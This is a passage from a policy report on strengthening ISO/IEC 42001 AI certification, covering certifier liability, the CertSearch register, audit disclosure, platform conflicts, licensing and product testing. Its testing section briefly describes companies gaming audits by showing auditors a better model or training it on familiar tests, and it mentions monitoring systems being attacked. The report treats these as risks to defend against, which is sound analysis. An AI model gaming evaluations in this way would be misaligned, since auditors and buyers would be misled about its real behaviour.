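In the earlier deterrence example, a certifier earned 1 million a year from leniency, and its 10% chance of losing an accreditation worth 3 million cost it 300,000 on average. Adding a 2% yearly chance of having to pay 39 million in damages raises the average cost to 1.08 million, which is more than the certifier earns from leniency.

But a certifier worth 3 million that owed 39 million would go bankrupt, and its owners would lose only the 3 million. A large group could also put risky certification into a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would help victims, but it makes certifiers careful only if insurers charge the lenient ones more. The insurance that ISO/IEC 42006 requires probably wouldn't pay a rejected applicant.

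It is also uncertain whether courts would extend the PIP rulings to ISO/IEC 42001. Those rulings concerned notified bodies with legal duties for medical devices, whereas AI certification is voluntary. An applicant would have to show that a proper audit would have prevented the rejection, which is harder than proving that an implant contains the wrong gel.

The PIP judgments establish that a court can hold a certifier liable to people it has no contract with, but no study seems to show that they made notified bodies stricter. A certifier might respond to the risk of liability by turning away risky clients instead of auditing them better.

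### A complete public register

A register addresses counterfeit certificates, false claims of accreditation, and companies that keep displaying a certificate after losing it. It does nothing about undeserved certificates from accredited certifiers.

CertSearch, the IAF's database, started in 2019 and for years was too incomplete to rely on. Milt Dentch, a critic, pointed out in the comments under Ramaley's *The Currency of Credibility* (2021) that the database held only 450,000 of 1.35 million certificates. Dentch searched it for several clients with accredited certificates and found fewer than a quarter of them, although the certifier's own website listed them. IAF CertSearch's *Vorgeschlagene Änderungen* later reported coverage of 35% and acknowledged that the funding model had not worked.

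Certifiers had stayed out of the database partly because they feared competitors would use it to poach their clients. Ramaley replied that the database had controls against bulk copying, but another critic objected that a competitor needs only a name and an address. This matters for strictness because a register also helps a lax certifier find clients who are unhappy with a strict one.

#### Is uploading compulsory?

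MD 28 (IAF, 2023) requires every accredited management system certifier to upload its certification data to the IAF's database from 26 October 2024. Certifiers must update the data at least monthly and correct errors within two weeks. They can claim an exemption if national law prevents them from uploading, and can hide details that would endanger national security or people's safety. If a certifier without an exemption refuses to upload, its accreditation body must record a nonconformity and, if necessary, impose sanctions.

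The deadline greatly increased uploads. The IAF estimated that the database held about half of all accredited certificates in May 2024. By January 2025, according to Johnston, 2,335 certification bodies had uploaded 2.55 million certificates, more than 1.4 million of them during the 12-month transition.

Enforcement depends on the country. UKAS's *Activation of CertSearch Account* (2024) reminded British certifiers of the deadline. *IAF Database (CertSearch)* (Garner, 2024) told ANAB-accredited certifiers that ANAB staff were reviewing the data. CAI, the Czech accreditation body, treats the rule as binding in its *Information for Certification bodies certifying management systems*.

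Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, doesn't enforce the publication requirement. It argues that ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from disclosing information about a client without written consent. It also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards whose certificates are particularly sensitive, and tells certifiers to clear publication with the client and the responsible authorities first. AI certificates from German certifiers may therefore be unpublished for legitimate reasons.

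The IAF no longer exists, but UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation* still lists MD 28 and notes that a new document, TECH-3-011, will replace it.

#### Why the ISO 9001 total jumped

The number of ISO 9001 certificates in the ISO Survey rose 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. The increase came mainly from China rather than from compulsory uploading to CertSearch, although Global STD gives CertSearch as the source of the 2024 figures.

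ISO counted 1,265,216 certificates in 2022. According to Umweltbundesamt, the total fell in 2023 because China's accreditation body did not take part. Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* says the reason for its absence isn't known. China was included again in 2024 with 651,851 certificates, slightly more than the entire increase from 2023. The rest of the world had 822,267, slightly below the 2023 total.

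The comparison is approximate because the 2023 total may include some Chinese companies whose certifiers had foreign accreditation, but certification clearly didn't grow by 76%. The change of source has also removed a useful check. Critics used to measure the database's coverage against the survey, which they can't do if the survey takes its numbers from the database.

#### How well the register works

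The database's administrator had detected 165 fraudulent certificates by early 2021, according to Ramaley, and the IAF newsletter estimated 20,000 a year by 2024. The rise suggests that a fuller register helps detect more false claims, but nobody outside the project seems to have checked the numbers.

DAkkS's *Warning* reports that somebody built a fake copy of CertSearch that was almost indistinguishable from the original. A supplier could send a buyer a link to such a copy, where a false certificate would appear valid.

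DAkkS prefers a digital seal on the certificate file, which software can check without a database. DAkkS isn't neutral, because it developed the seal. But a seal would work well alongside a register, because the seal shows that a file is genuine and the register shows whether the certificate has since been suspended.

The cost to certifiers is small, since they keep the data anyway. Buyers need a subscription for bulk checks and alerts.

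### Publishing audit days, findings and sanctions

Under MD 28, the public can see a certificate's scope, dates and status. The required data don't include the length of the audit, the auditor's findings or the reason for a suspension. A buyer can therefore confirm that a certificate is real but can't tell how much work went into it.

For ISO/IEC 42001, a useful entry would give the number of people counted, the audit days prescribed by the standard's table, the days the auditors spent, and the information the client withheld. A buyer who saw 8.5 days prescribed and two spent would have most of the information they need. The certifier already has these figures, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

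The leaked SOC 2 reports and New York's published bias audits show that disclosure makes bad audits easier to find, but they don't show that it makes auditors stricter. Some New York employers also evaded the publication rule by deciding that it didn't apply to them.

Audit findings are harder to publish sensibly than audit days. If buyers see that one supplier had six nonconformities and another had none, they will probably prefer the second, so suppliers will look for auditors who record none. An auditor could also call a nonconformity a "suggestion for improvement", as Oulisi did in China. Publishing the average number of nonconformities for each certifier would be better, because certifiers whose auditors hardly ever find any would stand out.

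DAkkS's point about confidentiality applies more strongly to audit reports than to the register, because the reports can contain details of security weaknesses. But the rule DAkkS cites allows disclosure with written consent, so accreditation bodies could require certifiers to include consent to a short public summary in every contract.

Accreditation bodies should publish their reasons for sanctioning certifiers. They already upload whether a certifier's accreditation is active, suspended or withdrawn, and have to mark voluntary changes. Another field could show whether a sanction was for unpaid fees or lax auditing, and whether a resignation was planned or forced. Certifiers might contest a suspension harder if the reason were published, so accreditation bodies would probably face more appeals.

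### Separating compliance platforms from auditors

A compliance platform that supplies both the documents and the auditor can threaten a certification body's income much more than any single client can. Suppose a certification body has 400 clients who all pay the same fee, and one platform introduced 300 of them. If a strict audit upsets one client, 0.25% of the body's income is at risk, but that rises to 75% if the platform stops recommending the body.

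The existing impartiality rules don't limit how much of a certifier's business can come from one source. Accreditation bodies could cap the share of a certifier's clients that any one platform introduces, ban commissions, and require each client to choose its certifier and pay it directly. These rules would bind the certifiers, so accreditation bodies wouldn't need any power over the platforms.

The evidence for this safeguard is mostly the conflict of interest itself. The allegations against Delve describe what can go wrong, but Delve disputes them, and nobody has compared audits arranged by platforms with other audits. Small companies would lose the discount and convenience of a package, which may be why they chose a platform.

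A platform could get around a ban on commissions by listing "recommended" auditors and dropping the strict ones. A cap would be harder to evade, although a platform could split into several companies. Accreditation bodies would need to ask both the certifier and its clients how the clients found their auditor.

### State licensing of certifiers

A licensing law would apply even to unaccredited certifiers. It could ban the sale of certificates without a license and let inspectors examine files and impose fines.

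China has such a system, and its regulator wants to keep adjusting it. The regulator released a revised draft of the rules for comment in July 2023, and SESEC's *Regulations on Certification and Accreditation* (2023) translates that draft. In cases published in September 2026, inspectors found forged audit files and revoked licences. Most accreditation bodies cannot show that they have done as much.

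But the state also controlled Chinese certifiers a decade earlier, when the 40 interviewees described certificates for sale. New York licensed its car testing stations, but competition still made them lenient. Notified bodies also need a state's approval, and TÜV Rheinland had it when its auditors accepted PIP's purchase orders. A licence is useful mainly because the government can revoke it, and that threat deters certifiers only if inspectors look for violations often enough.

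For AI certificates, the simplest version would be to license anyone who certifies to ISO/IEC 42001 in a given country. The government would have to pay inspectors who understand AI, or charge certifiers for them. A mill could move abroad and sell online, so the law would also have to stop companies from using foreign certificates, for instance in tenders, unless the government recognised the certifier. That rule could easily end up protecting domestic certifiers from competition.

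### Testing the AI system during the audit

The easiest test to add to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be a repeat of one the client has already run. If the software company claims that its model's decisions match those of experienced recruiters on 70% of applications, the auditor could choose 200 new applications, have recruiters judge them, and compare their decisions with the model's. If only 55% matched, the shortfall would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

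The auditor could also test for bias by taking 1,000 applications, changing only the name and other signs of the applicant's sex, and running both versions through the model. Running the test costs very little, and two days of an auditor's time would add $1,600.

Good evidence shows that such tests can produce results others can check. New York's auditors calculate specific ratios, and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems by attacking them. The EU's medical device rules already combine an audit of the manufacturer with tests of its products. No evidence yet shows whether adding tests to ISO/IEC 42001 audits would make AI systems safer or fairer.

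A company could give the auditor a better version of the model than its customers get. The auditor could make this difficult by testing the live product through an ordinary customer account, on a date the company doesn't know. A company could also train the model to do well on familiar tests. New test questions would help with that, at least for something as narrow as ranking applications.

The certificate would also have to state what the auditor tested and the result. Otherwise buyers would assume that the model had passed a general standard that doesn't exist.

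### Cost, capacity and secrecy

These safeguards would noticeably raise the cost of an audit for a small company. For the software company, the assignment fund, back-checks, half a day of unannounced audit and two days of tests would add about $2,700 to the $6,800 audit, or 40%. If it certified only its chatbot, with four people and a five-day audit, the same safeguards would add about $2,400 to a $4,000 audit, or 61%. Accreditation bodies could reduce the added cost by requiring the tests only for systems that can seriously harm people, which would include a ranking model but usually not a chatbot on a help page.

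The shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than money. ISO/IEC 42006 already has a temporary exception that lets people without experience of AI audits lead them. If every audit included two days of testing, the same auditors could audit fewer clients. Publishing the number of audit days would take almost no time, and back-checking 2% of certificates would take far less than the testing, which is a reason to start with back-checks.

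Some companies will refuse to share secrets, such as training data and unpatched security flaws, with a randomly assigned auditor who recently worked for a competitor. But most of the safeguards don't require companies to share these secrets. An auditor can test a ranking model without seeing its code, and knowing how long an audit took doesn't reveal how the model works.

The most serious objection is that strict schemes lose clients to lax ones. BBBOnLine's careful privacy seal attracted few websites and closed to new applicants, while TRUSTe's weaker seal did much better. A certification body that adopted all nine safeguards on its own would probably also attract few clients.

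CertSearch's history suggests a way to avoid this. When uploading was voluntary, most certificates stayed out of the database. Once nearly all accredited certifiers had to upload from the same day, they added more than a million certificates within a year, because they no longer risked losing clients by joining before their competitors. Global ACI could introduce back-checks and the publication of audit days in the same way.

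Even then, a company could hire an unaccredited certifier, and an accreditation body could decline to enforce the rule, as Germany's did. Buyers would have to refuse unaccredited certificates, or governments would have to require accredited ones for public contracts.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Already in ISO/IEC 42006? |
|---|---|---|---|
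| Assigned auditors and a common fund | The client chooses and pays its auditor | Strong for pollution audits as part of a package; untested for ISO audits | No |
| Back-checks and test purchases | Skipped audits and accredited mills | Fairly strong for back-checks of measurements, again as part of a package; one published test purchase | No |
| Unannounced audits | Companies prepare for the visit or hide problems | Moderate; plausible from PIP, but no comparison with announced ISO audits | No; ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows them for particular reasons |
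| Liability to third parties | Certifiers don't pay for the harm | Weak on strictness; French courts have shown that claims are possible | Partly; requires insurance or an alternative, but not product liability cover |
| Complete public register | Counterfeit, expired and falsely accredited certificates | Moderate; many reported detections, but no outside check | No; MD 28 requires it |
| Publishing audit days, findings and sanctions | Buyers can't see how good an audit was | Moderate for exposing bad audits; weak for making auditors stricter | Partly; the certificate states its scope, but not audit days or findings |
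| Separating platforms from auditors | Certifiers depend on whoever sends them clients | Weak; disputed allegations and a clear conflict of interest | Partly; limits consultancy, but not referrals |
| State licensing | Mills outside accreditation, and overseers with few powers | Mixed; some licences revoked in China, but misconduct continued under licensing there and elsewhere | No |
| Direct tests of AI systems | The audit checks procedures but not the product | Good for producing results that others can check; no evidence yet on safety | No |
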